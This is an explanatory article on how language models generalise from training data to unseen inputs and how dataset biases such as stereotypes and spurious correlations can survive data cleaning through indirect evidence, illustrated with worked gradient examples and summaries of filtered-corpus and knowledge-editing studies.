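# How language models generalise to unseen inputs and why this can perpetuate dataset biases

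## Training data, unseen inputs and three meanings of bias

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. Chatbots, translation systems and many text classifiers use such models. Most inputs longer than a few words are new, meaning that the exact string appears nowhere in the training text, and the model responds to them by extending regularities it learned from that text. Researchers call this generalisation, whether or not the answer is right. The regularities include grammar and facts about the world, but also the habits of the people who wrote and labelled the examples and the stereotypes found throughout ordinary web pages, and training does not separate the two kinds.

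### Predicting the next token

Given a stretch of text, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model reads "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a 0.44 probability of coming next and "the" 0.33. To generate text, a program picks a token, appends it and runs the network again.

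During training, the program compares the forecast with the token that actually came next. The loss at that position is −log p(actual next token). If the next word was "all", a probability of 0.44 gives a loss of 0.82, using natural logarithms, and a probability of 0.90 would have given 0.11. After each batch, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the network's weights in the direction that lowers the average loss over the text. Perplexity, the usual score for a model on fresh text, is the exponential of the average loss on that text, so lower is better.

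That formula contains only the probability of the token the writer used. Truth and fairness affect it only to the extent that they influenced what people wrote. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The professor said that he". A model trained on many such sentences may come to associate professors with male pronouns, by the same process through which it learns that roses are flowers.

In pretraining, developers run this procedure on a very large body of general text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later round of training on chosen examples, such as medical text, instructions with good replies, or sentences with labels. The same procedure works for labelling. To classify a film review, one can end the prompt with "The sentiment of this sentence is" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". The model therefore learns a quirk in how people assigned the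 labels in the same way as it learns a fact about English. BERT and RoBERTa, two older models common in research on dataset bias, instead learn to fill in masked words from the text on both sides, and researchers then fine-tune them as classifiers.

### Why a model cannot look up the answer

If a model only searched its stored training text for a passage that matched the input, it would find no match for almost all possible strings of ten tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^10, or about 10^47, such strings. Real vocabularies are about that size or larger. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists 50,272 tokens for the OPT models of 2022 and 201,088 for the gpt-oss models of 2025, and the larger vocabulary would raise the count to about 10^53. Training text runs to some 10^13 tokens; *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared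 Geometry* (2026) gives 18 trillion for one family of open models. A text of 10^13 tokens contains at most about 10^13 different ten-token strings, or one in 10^34 of those possible with the smaller vocabulary.

This arithmetic overstates the difficulty, because most of the possible strings are gibberish that nobody will ever type. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) searched the Pile, a training corpus of 334 billion tokens, for strings from Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the corpus was complete. They found that 98% of the ten-token strings and 5% of the two-token strings were absent. A corpus fifty times larger would contain more of them, but many would probably still be missing.

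Lookup alone can still predict many tokens correctly. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a predictor that finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the prompt that also occurs in the corpus, then predicts whatever followed that run there. On human-written documents, it got 47% of next tokens right. The typical match was only six tokens long, and the predictor ignored everything before the match. When the match was at least fifteen tokens long, it was right over three quarters of the time. It was good at finishing long words and stock phrases but poor at recalling facts, probably because it used too little of the context.

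Neural models also copy. Merrill and colleagues found that text from Pythia-12B, a model trained on the Pile, repeated strings of five or more tokens from its training data somewhat more often than new human writing did. Yet 93% of the model's ten-token strings did not appear in that data. For most of what a model reads and writes, the training data contains no matching passage, so the model has to predict from patterns found across many passages.

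### Three kinds of unseen input

Some new inputs lie much further from the training data than others. The closest are new sentences of a familiar kind. A researcher shuffles a dataset, trains a model on most of it and tests it on the rest, so both parts share the same writers, topics and habits. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), which classified over 400 papers on the subject, describes this random split as the common test for decades.

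Some unseen inputs combine familiar parts in a new way. A model may have seen "purple" in thousands of sentences and "stapler" in thousands of others, but never the two together. To handle "the purple stapler" correctly, it has to recombine what it learned about each word. Hupkes and colleagues call this ability compositional generalisation.

Unseen inputs can also come from a different source or population than the training data. A translation system trained on edited prose may be given internet slang, a classifier of product reviews may be given reviews of a product that did not exist when its training ended, and a model trained on one group's English may have to process another's. If inputs x and labels y follow a distribution p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), a change of source can alter p(x), which inputs appear and how often, p(y | x), which label goes with a given input, or both. Changes in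 p(y | x) matter most for bias. When data is split at random into training and test sets, an accidental correlation in the training data also holds in the test data, so a model that relies on it scores better. This reliance shows up only on data where the correlation fails.

In *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) examined how much performance depends on resemblance to the training text. They trained models of up to 3.4 billion parameters from scratch on four corpora and compared each corpus with ten tests. They measured mismatch by the cross-entropy −Σ Q(w) log P(w), where Q(w) is the frequency of a word in the test and P(w) its frequency in the corpus. Corpora with a closer match gave higher accuracy on every test. All four contained nearly the whole vocabulary of the tests, so they differed in how often the words appeared.

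Corpora differ in many other ways, so Kim and colleagues also filtered a single web corpus to bring its word frequencies closer to those of seven tests. With the amount of training text held equal, accuracy on the seven tests rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit improvement in the match. Accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend. The estimate comes from five levels of filtering and a fairly small model, and I would not expect it to hold for large models.

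### Three meanings of bias

*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) notes that "bias" has several meanings in this field. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) traces these meanings to a common idea, the violation of a standard of symmetry, and argues that a violation can be good, bad or unavoidable depending on the standard.

Inductive bias, the unavoidable kind, is a learner's own preference among patterns that fit the data equally well. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows by counting that no learner can do without one. Suppose a function f assigns to each whole number from 0 to 18 a number in the same range, and the data give f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. There are 19^16 functions that agree with the data, and 19^15 of them give each possible value of f(0).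 A learner with no preference among functions must therefore assign each value a probability of 1/19, as it would with no data. Most people would guess the rule f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. The rule f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taking the remainder after division by 19, fits the data equally well and gives f(0) = 9. Choosing between these rules requires a preference that comes from outside the data.

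Language models also need inductive biases to generalise. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) argues that without them, the models could at best reproduce their training data. Pretraining can change which patterns a model prefers during later fine-tuning. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) describes an experiment in which RoBERTa was trained on examples that a grammatical rule and a surface cue explained equally well, then tested on examples where the two disagreed. Pretraining did lead RoBERTa to prefer the grammatical rule, but only after a great deal of text. Inductive biases are not faults in a dataset, but they help determine which of a dataset's faults a model picks up.

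A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the dataset but does not follow from the task. Serrano and colleagues give an example from SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, which is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. The word "nobody" appears in 2,381 of the training examples, and 2,368 of those are labelled "contradiction". But the word alone does not determine the correct label, since "Nobody is in the room" follows from "The room is empty". A model that labels this pair "contradiction" is wrong by the standard of the task, and the error need not involve any social group.

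A stereotype may not count as an error by the standard of the task. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent", and checks to which version the model assigns a higher probability. If web pages contain the insult more often than the compliment, a preference for "lazy" lowers the loss on fresh web pages as well as on the training text. The association is unfair to the people it describes, but that judgement has to come from outside the data. A stereotype can therefore leave every accuracy score unchanged, unlike the spurious correlation, which testing accuracy on "nobody" examples with unusual labels will expose.

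A pattern can be both a spurious correlation and a stereotype. Hupkes and colleagues cite classifiers that rated "I am a gay man" as highly toxic because "gay" often occurs in abusive comments. Such ratings are wrong, and they also harm gay people. "Dataset bias" covers both kinds of pattern. It means any pattern in the data that the task gives no reason to rely on, or that would be unfair to rely on.

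### Measuring an association

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how much more often two things occur together than they would if they were independent:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The invented counts below describe 10,000 sentences, each with exactly one of the two pronouns.

| | "he" | "she" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "professor" | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Without "professor" | 4,920 | 4,980 | 9,900 |
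| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

If the pronoun were independent of the word "professor", half of the 100 "professor" sentences would contain "he". The actual number is 80, so the PMI of "professor" and "he" is log₂(80/50), or about 0.68. For "she" it is log₂(20/50), or about −1.32. The two values differ by two bits because "he" appears in four times as many of these sentences as "she".

PMI can also measure the association between a word and a label. If a third of all SNLI examples carried the label "contradiction", the PMI of that label with "nobody" would be about 1.58, just below the maximum for a label that common. PMI can be misleading for rare words. A word that occurs only once in the 10,000 sentences, beside "he", has a PMI of 1 with "he", which is higher than the PMI of "professor" with "he" but is based on a single sentence.

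Yahia and colleagues compared PMI in two training corpora with the preferences of models trained on them, controlling for word frequency. Models tended to show a stronger stereotyped preference on sentence pairs that had a stronger stereotyped association in the corpus. The correlation was absent before training and significant from step 2,000 onwards; one of the models was trained for 143,000 steps.

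### Cleaning data, and the claim about it

Cleaning means changing data to remove a bias. Filtering deletes text, for example every page that contains a blocklisted word or that a classifier scores as toxic. Redaction keeps the text but blanks out identifiers, such as the names and pronouns in biographies. Redaction can leave proxies, which are features that reveal a person's group without naming it, such as the name of a women's college.

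Balancing evens out correlations by adding, dropping or reweighting examples. Serrano and colleagues looked for example weights that would give every label the same total weight among the examples containing a given word. For "nobody" taken alone, with three labels, the 13 exceptions would together need twice the weight of the 2,368 contradictions, so each exception would count about 364 times as much as a contradiction. In practice, they had to balance thousands of words at once and could do so only approximately.

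All of these methods act on patterns that somebody has identified, and the model learns from whatever is left. Serrano and colleagues concluded from their experiments that reducing bias cannot be purely a matter of fixing data. Research on grammar gives a similar reason to doubt that fixing data is enough. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models learned grammatical patterns even after researchers had removed the sentences containing them from the training data.

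The claim at issue is that removing direct evidence of a bias from the training data does not stop a model from learning that bias if the remaining text contains enough indirect evidence to infer it.

Read loosely, this claim is true by definition, because one could call any bias that survived cleaning inferable and any bias that disappeared not inferable. It becomes testable when someone specifies in advance which remaining text should support the pattern, or measures how often a given kind of cleaning leaves a given model with the bias.

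## How a learned regularity reaches a new case

A language model makes all its predictions with one shared set of weights, so training that makes one sentence more probable also shifts the probability of sentences about other things. The size of the shift depends largely on how similarly the network represents the two sentences. Because training on other sentences can shift predictions in this way, a bias may survive the deletion of every sentence that expresses it.

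### Similar contexts give similar vectors

The network represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers (thousands of them in a large model). Each layer adjusts these vectors using the preceding tokens, and the last layer produces a vector h that summarises the text so far. Each token w in the vocabulary also has an output vector u(w). The score of w as the next token is the inner product u(w) · h, the sum of the two vectors' entry-by-entry products. The score is large when both vectors have large magnitudes and point in similar directions.

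Suppose the training text contains "the canary sang". After "the canary", the loss falls fastest if h moves in the direction

u(sang) − Σ p(w) u(w),

which leads towards the output vector of "sang" and away from the average of all the output vectors, weighted by the probabilities the network gave them. Gradient descent changes the weights so as to move h roughly that way, and those weights include the entries of the vector for "canary". Other sentences push the vector for "sparrow" in much the same direction, because "sparrow" also comes before "sang", "flew" and "nested". After many steps the two words have similar vectors, even if no sentence mentions both. "Salmon" comes before "swam" and "spawned", and its vector ends up further away.

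"Nurse" and "caregiver" both appear near "patient", "bed" and "night shift". A model gives them similar vectors for reasons that may have nothing to do with gender.

### One training step, worked through

Take a simple yes-or-no predictor that gives input x a score z(x) and turns it into a probability p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−z(x))). The gradient ∇z(x) lists, for each weight, how fast the score would change if that weight rose. Training on an example x with the correct answer y (1 for yes, 0 for no) moves the weights by η (y − p(x)) ∇z(x), where η is the step size. If the step is small, the score of any other input x′ changes by about

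Δz(x′) ≈ η · (y − p(x)) · [∇z(x′) · ∇z(x)].

The middle factor is the error on the training example, so a surprising example moves predictions more than an expected one. The bracket is the inner product of the two gradients, and it is large when the two scores depend on the same weights in the same way. When it is zero, the training example does not change the other prediction, and when it is negative, it moves the other prediction in the opposite direction. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) derives the formula for predictors with many possible outputs, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a version for language models, in which the neglected error grows with the square of the step size. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) points out that one example is as informative about a second as the second is about the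 first, because an inner product is the same in either order.

As an example, suppose each item has a vector x of two numbers and its score is w · x, where the two weights w start at zero. The gradient of the score is the item's vector, and the formula for the score is exact. Because the weights are zero, all probabilities start at 0.5. Suppose the model is then trained once, with a step size of 2, on the statement that the canary, whose vector is (1, 0.2), has some property. The error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the weights move by 2 × 0.5 × (1, 0.2) and become (1, 0.2).

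| Animal | Occupation | Vector | New score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| canary | nurse | (1, 0.2) | 1.04 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| sparrow | caregiver | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| salmon | welder | (0.1, 1) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

One statement about canaries has changed the prediction for sparrows almost as much as the prediction for canaries. The same arithmetic improves the prediction for sparrows if the property is "can sing" and makes it worse if the property is "is yellow".

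The second column assigns the same three vectors to occupations. Suppose the property is that the next pronoun is "she", and the only training example is "The nurse said that she was late". The probability of "she" rises to 0.74 for the nurse, 0.72 for the caregiver and 0.57 for the welder. The calculation used no sentences about caregivers, so deleting all such sentences beforehand would not have changed these probabilities.

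Corrections spread in the same way. If the next training example is "The caregiver said that he was late", one more step of the same size lowers the probability of "she" from 0.72 to 0.42 for the caregiver and from 0.74 to 0.41 for the nurse.

### Evidence from edited facts

Researchers can test whether language models behave like this by changing one stored fact and checking what else changes. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, used editing methods that alter a model's weights directly. In one of their examples, an edit makes the model name Syria as Leonardo DiCaprio's country of citizenship, and the model should then infer that he speaks Arabic. For each pair of facts, they computed the cosine between the two gradients, which is their inner product after both are scaled to length one. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, edits carried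 over better to related facts with more similar gradients, with correlations of up to 0.85.

After the edit, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients of the statement and its negation were very similar. In a model trained on Chinese and English, the gradients for the same fact in the two languages had a cosine similarity near zero, and edits made in one language mostly did not carry over to the other. Transfer thus followed gradient similarity, even where logic required a different result.

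Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between the gradient measure and an edit's effect on facts it should have left alone. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, studied such side effects in three models of up to 8 billion parameters, using 11,427 facts. Before any edit, they compared the internal vectors of two facts at a single middle layer. The similarity of the vectors predicted how much an edit to one fact would disturb the other, with rank correlations of about 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for gradient similarity on the same pairs. Some of the disturbed facts were unrelated in meaning to the edited one. For example, an edit about politics could change an answer about music. The editing methods rewrite selected layers instead of training the whole network, so these correlations may be higher than ordinary training would give.

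### Similarity changes during training

The formula covers one small step. Over a long training run, the network's vectors change, and so do its similarities. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* notes that the similarities stay almost constant in very wide networks that take very small steps. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), they also stayed fairly stable while a network learned to read handwritten digits. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that penalising movement away from the pretrained weights during fine-tuning can keep the similarities close to fixed.

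In pretraining, by contrast, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that both the weights and the internal vectors moved far from their starting values, so a calculation based on the initial similarities could not have explained the result. They trained models of 124 million to 4.5 billion parameters for their paper, *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*.

They also found that changing the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), or moderately changing the network's design, raised or lowered the loss by about the same amount on all kinds of text. Changing the source of the training text, however, could alter which tokens the model predicted well relative to others. This suggests that a developer who wants a model to learn different regularities will have more success changing the text than the optimiser. But the comparison used averages over batches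 of text, which could hide differences on rare patterns.

### How a network forms categories

The worked example took the vectors as given. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) shows how a network can learn such vectors from a list of which items have which properties. Saxe and colleagues studied deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one table of weights and the result by another: ŷ = W₂W₁x. The first result, W₁x, is the network's internal vector for the item. Each item has its own input, so the network starts with no information about which items are alike. Because these networks lack the non-linear steps of a language model, the researchers could solve the equations for the whole course of learning.

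A small example, close to one of theirs, has four items and seven properties. All four items grow. The canary and the salmon move, while the oak and the rose have roots. Each item also has a property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits the table of items and properties into independent patterns, each with a strength s. The strongest pattern is what all four items have in common (s ≈ 2.65). The contrast between animals and plants comes next (1.73), followed by the contrasts between canary and salmon and between oak and rose (1 each).

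The network starts with small weights and takes about (τ/s) ln(s/ε) to learn a pattern of strength s, where τ depends on the learning rate and ε is the pattern's tiny initial strength in the network. A pattern half as strong takes roughly twice as long, so the network learns broad distinctions before fine ones. If each stage finished before the next began, the network's predictions for "flies" would be as follows.

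| Patterns learned so far | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all items share | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Also animals against plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Also canary against salmon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second stage, the network assigns each animal the average for animals, so it predicts flying for the salmon as strongly as for the canary, although every training example about the salmon contradicts this. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to some children's false belief that worms have bones. A network with a single table of weights learns all the patterns at nearly the same pace and never goes through this stage.

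The salmon's error disappears because the data include the fact that salmon do not fly. A newly introduced property has no such check. If someone teaches the network a new property of item i by changing only the weights that lead from the internal vectors to that property, the prediction for item j is

(hᵢ · hⱼ) / |hᵢ|²,

where h is an item's internal vector. This is the same inner-product rule as before. In the four-item network, a new property of the canary reaches the salmon at full strength during the second stage and at 37% once training is complete. The oak gets 21% and then 14%. More training narrows the spread, but some of it remains, and no example in the data corrects it.

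Saxe and colleagues also worked out when a network can detect a category at all. Suppose that Kₒ of Nₒ items tend to share K_f of N_f properties, each present with probability p within the category and q elsewhere. The network learns the category only if

[(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] · KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f) > 1.

When the first factor equals 1, the expression comes to 1.26 for a category of 40 items and 40 properties among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties. The network can therefore detect the category, even though it is unlabelled and occupies only a thousandth of the table. Breaking the category's link to 20 of its 40 properties would lower the value to 0.63, and the network would no longer learn the category. In this simple setting, cleaning the data succeeds if it removes enough of the links between a category's items and their properties. The theory gives no such threshold for a language model,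 and linear networks cannot represent meanings that depend on context.

### A hidden family tree of invented words

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas in real language models, using invented words so that the models could have no earlier associations with them. They arranged eight invented names in a tree that branches three times, and gave every group in the tree two properties of its own, so names in the same pair shared six properties, names in neighbouring pairs shared four, and the rest shared two. The training text consisted of sentences such as "bisder gruffles deakly", in 30 phrasings, and never mentioned the groups. For 5,000 training steps, the researchers mixed these sentences into the ordinary pretraining text of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, where they made up about 2–4% of the tokens.

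One further property appeared only with "bisder", as in "bisder chubbles bragely", and never with "ruper", the other name in the pair. Six control properties each appeared with one name from outside the pair. The researchers then compared the probability the model assigned to "bragely" after "ruper chubbles" with the probabilities it assigned to the endings of the six control properties. None of these sentences about "ruper" had occurred in training.

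The models gave the highest probabilities to the pairings in their training text. Among the other pairings, they gave clearly higher probabilities to a name with its partner's property than to a name with the property of a more distant name. This difference vanished when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text. The transfer must therefore have come from the overlap in properties, since nothing else in the setup indicated which names belonged together.

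The more properties two names shared, the more similar their internal vectors became, as one would expect from Saxe and colleagues' theory. Using only these vectors, a clustering program rebuilt the whole tree for the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters and nearly all of it for a Pythia model with 160 million. It could not do so with the vectors from before training.

Models transferred more if they had read more ordinary text before training on the invented words. Larger models transferred less when the amount of invented text stayed the same. Their preference for the partner's property shrank with size, both across Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and from the 1-billion to the 7-billion OLMo 2 model. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can store each pairing separately, so there is less pressure to group the names. This fits the finding that the larger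 Pythia models memorised the pairings faster and showed less transfer in the first 1,000 steps.

This result may not hold for models as they are usually trained, because developers normally give larger models more text and the experiment held the text fixed. Each model also kept the learning rate of its original training run, so size was not the only difference. Strong transfer is also not always desirable. Sobotka and colleagues count transfer as correct when it follows the tree, but the text doesn't establish whether rupers chubble bragely. For a property like "is yellow", or a stereotype, a model that transfers less makes fewer mistakes.

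Once the invented sentences stopped appearing in training, both recall and transfer faded within a few hundred steps. A prompt with enough examples of a different grouping could also override the learned one. Social stereotypes recur throughout web text, so a model in ordinary pretraining would seldom go long enough without them to forget them in the same way. The invented tree was also much tidier than any real category, since it had no exceptions and appeared in every batch. In preliminary runs with sparser exposure, the models failed to learn even the stated facts. But the ordering of the results stayed the same in a check with much larger batches, where the invented text made up only about 0.1% of the tokens.

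### Do models mature from copying to generalising?

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the common picture of pretraining as steady growth, in which a model first copies surface patterns and later learns to generalise. They tested checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that developers save during training, from OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Apertus models with 8 and 70 billion. In their tests, following a shallow pattern gives a different answer from doing the task. One prompt lists solved sums whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, then gives a new sum. If the new sum after three examples is 68 − 60, continuing the count gives 4, while doing the subtraction gives 8.

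On this test, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Other tests showed similar swings. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, the same model could identify Adolf Hitler about 90% of the time from a list of harmless biographical facts, written as first-person answers. But its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as the name of Hitler's doctor, varied between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next.

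Wen and colleagues checked several mundane explanations for the swings. Accuracy on ten ordinary datasets stayed steady over the same checkpoints, so the models had not become worse at everything. The swings also appeared in the probabilities of the answers, so they were not an artefact of scoring each answer as right or wrong. A single extra training step barely changed the results. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them.

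Their explanation is that general and shallow solutions compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training text determines which one the model uses. For the arithmetic test, they continued training the 32-billion-parameter model on text that had earlier favoured one solution or the other, and the model adopted the corresponding behaviour. This supports the claim that the data influences which solution the model uses, but the experiment was small and covered only one test, which they had also used to choose the text.

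The results show progress, but not steady progress. The larger models did the real task more often, while the 7-billion-parameter model stayed near 0% on some tests throughout. This does not contradict the weaker transfer that Sobotka and colleagues found in larger models, because the two studies measured different things. Wen and colleagues measured whether a model carries out a task despite a misleading pattern, after training on trillions of tokens, while *Latent Taxonomies* measured how far a barely supported fact spreads.

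Calling one of these behaviours "copying" is also misleading, because a model that answers 4 after 1, 2, 3 has generalised too, but from the wrong regularity. Both rules fit the examples, and the model's inductive bias shifted between them during training while the usual scores stayed flat.

For dataset bias, this means that a test result for one checkpoint may not hold for the next, and one test cannot replace another. When Wen and colleagues swapped the labels "positive" and "negative" in the prompt, the checkpoints that followed the swap on one set of film reviews often didn't follow it on another, and the correlation between the two sets was only 0.43. Fine-tuning on insecure computer code also affected checkpoints differently, making some more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions and others slightly less likely.

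### What memorisation explains

Memorisation, in the narrow sense, means storing a particular input together with what followed it. It explains how a model can recite a passage or complete "bisder chubbles" correctly, but not the prediction about "ruper", because the training text contained no such pairing to store. It also cannot explain why the partner's property beat the controls, or why removing the shared properties eliminated the difference.

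Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, trained transformers of 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters on invented nouns, each paired with one fixed shape and with varying colours and textures. The models chose the right shape for every noun in the training data but scored at chance (50–52%) on new nouns. That score is weak evidence against generalisation, because the main test asked which of two shapes belonged to a noun that had never occurred anywhere, and no learner could know the answer.

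In a second, fairer test, Cacioli put a sentence stating a new noun's shape into the prompt and then asked about that noun. The average rank of the correct shape improved from 5.65 to 4.28. It improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun, so the models had merely raised the probability of a word they had just read. The new nouns also had untrained vectors that were almost identical inside the network (average cosine about 0.999), so a network that transfers by similarity would have no informative similarities to use. The study shows a limit of very small models on repetitive text, but it does not show that language models only memorise.

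Memorising exceptions also limits transfer. In the two-number example, suppose the canary should have a score of 1 and the sparrow a score of −1. The only weights that fit are about (4.2, −15.8), which are far larger than before and lower the salmon's score to about −15.4. With two numbers per word, a single exception distorts the other scores. A vector with thousands of entries can store many exceptions with little distortion, provided those exceptions appear in the data. This is consistent with the larger Pythia models memorising faster and transferring less.

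Even associations that a model seems to have memorised can affect other cases. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, studied the German words for "the", which depend on the gender of the noun and its role in the sentence. One form can serve several combinations of gender and role, as "der" does for masculine subjects and feminine indirect objects. The researchers searched for weight changes that would switch the article in one combination, and penalised any effect on the others. These changes still often altered the article in unrelated combinations. They conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised links between words and contexts instead of a general rule. The finding does not settle the matter, because a network that followed the rule might also use the same weights for several combinations that take "der".

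Deleting a sentence from the training data prevents a model from memorising it and removes its effect on predictions about similar words. The sentences about those similar words remain, and each training step on them also shifts the model's prediction for the deleted case.

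## Learning what the data never states

The most thorough tests of whether a model can learn a deleted pattern from the remaining sentences have used grammar. Researchers can find every phrase like "those horses" in a corpus more easily than every stereotype, so they can check that a construction has been removed. English speakers also mostly agree on which sentences are correct, which makes it easier to test whether the model learned the construction anyway.

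### Direct evidence, indirect evidence and inferability

A filter is a rule that decides whether each training sentence contains a given pattern. The sentences it catches are direct evidence for the pattern. Indirect evidence consists of any other sentences that make the model more likely to predict the pattern. Researchers can recognise direct evidence by reading it, but to show that sentences are indirect evidence, they have to train a model without them and check whether its predictions get worse.

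A pattern is inferable if the model still learns it once the direct evidence has gone. Let S(D) be the model's test score after training on the corpus D, let D* be the corpus without the direct evidence, and let b be the score of a model that knows nothing about the pattern. The pattern is inferable when S(D*) is greater than b, and the fraction

[S(D*) − b] / [S(D) − b]

gives the share of the learning that survived. The answer depends on the learner, the remaining text and the test, so the same pattern may be inferable for one model and not for another.

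What counts as indirect evidence also depends on the filter. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, by Dai, Zhou, Viswanathan and Frank, studies several phenomena, including the agreement between words like "those" and the nouns that follow. Its filter for this agreement catches a phrase only if the noun is on a list of 450 nouns from the test. "Products" is not on the list, so the sentence "It is not positioned to compete with those products" counts as indirect evidence. That is correct if the pattern is that "those" goes with "horses", but if the pattern is that "those" takes plural nouns in general, the filter has missed a piece of direct evidence. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model learned the pattern without seeing it.

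Whether a sentence is direct or indirect evidence of a bias also depends on how broadly the bias is defined. "The caregiver said that she was late" is indirect evidence about nurses but direct evidence about people in caring jobs. A claim that a bias survived data cleaning therefore means little unless the reader knows how broad a definition of the bias the filter used.

### Deleting a construction and training again

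Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) introduced filtered-corpus training. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they wrote a filter, deleted every sentence it matched from a Wikipedia corpus of about 83 million words and trained a new model on the rest. They then tested the model on minimal pairs from BLiMP, a large collection of paired sentences that differ as little as possible, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". The model passes if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

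According to Dai and colleagues' summary, the deletions generally had modest effects. In *Finding Structure in Language Models*, a thesis with a chapter on the study, Jumelet (2024) concludes that models can generalise from indirect evidence. For most phenomena, the filters deleted too much rather than too little. For three phenomena, however, including the agreement of "those" with its noun, they deleted the construction only when it contained words from the test. Much of what a model learned about these three may therefore have come from sentences like the one about products.

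Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied an unusual construction found in phrases such as "a beautiful five days". The article "a" normally requires a singular noun, yet English speakers accept the phrase. The construction appeared in only 2,448 of the 11.5 million utterances in a training corpus of 100 million words. To pass a test item, a model had to score the correct phrase above four faulty versions, one with the wrong word order and three that each lacked the article, the adjective or the number.

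Models trained on the full corpus passed 70% of the items, and models trained without the 2,448 utterances passed 47%. A model that scored the five versions in each item at random would pass 20% of the time, because all four comparisons involve the same correct phrase. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which assumes that the four comparisons are independent. The models trained without the utterances kept 54% of the full-corpus models' above-chance accuracy if chance is 20%, or 64% if it is 6.25%.

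Some examples could have escaped the filter. To test whether a few hundred examples could teach a construction, Misra and Mahowald replaced 300 of the phrases, about 12%, with a scrambled version such as "90 whopping a pages" and left the others in place. The models' scores on the scrambled order hardly changed, which suggests that so few examples were not enough. Even models that saw the scrambled order in place of every original phrase passed only 37% of the items that tested it, compared with 47% for models tested on a real construction they had never seen.

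The researchers then looked for the source of this knowledge by deleting related constructions as well. Without sentences that treat a plural measure as a single unit, such as "a few days is all we need", the models gave unseen examples of the construction a probability 36.5% lower on average. Deleting a much larger random portion of the corpus had a smaller effect. Phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine" look more like the construction, but deleting them had almost no effect, so surface resemblance was a poor guide to what the models had used. The "few days" sentences were also 25 times as common as the construction, and someone cleaning the corpus would have had little reason to suspect them.

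When the models had seen the construction itself, deleting related constructions had much less effect. Models also generalised better from direct examples with many different adjectives and nouns than from the same number of repetitive ones.

### How an influence function picks sentences

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which constructions might help. Dai and colleagues instead ranked all 2.4 million sentences in their training corpus using an influence function, which estimates how much worse a model would do on the grammar test if it were trained without a given sentence. Measuring this directly would require training a new model for each sentence.

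Let f measure how badly the model does on the test, and let zᵢ be one training sentence. The estimate is

f(trained without zᵢ) − f(trained with zᵢ) ≈ (1/N) · qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

where N is the number of sentences, gᵢ is the gradient of the model's loss on the sentence, and q is the gradient of f. A large positive value means that the model would do worse without the sentence. Without the factor H⁻¹, this would be the inner product of two gradients, the same quantity that determines how far one training step shifts another prediction.

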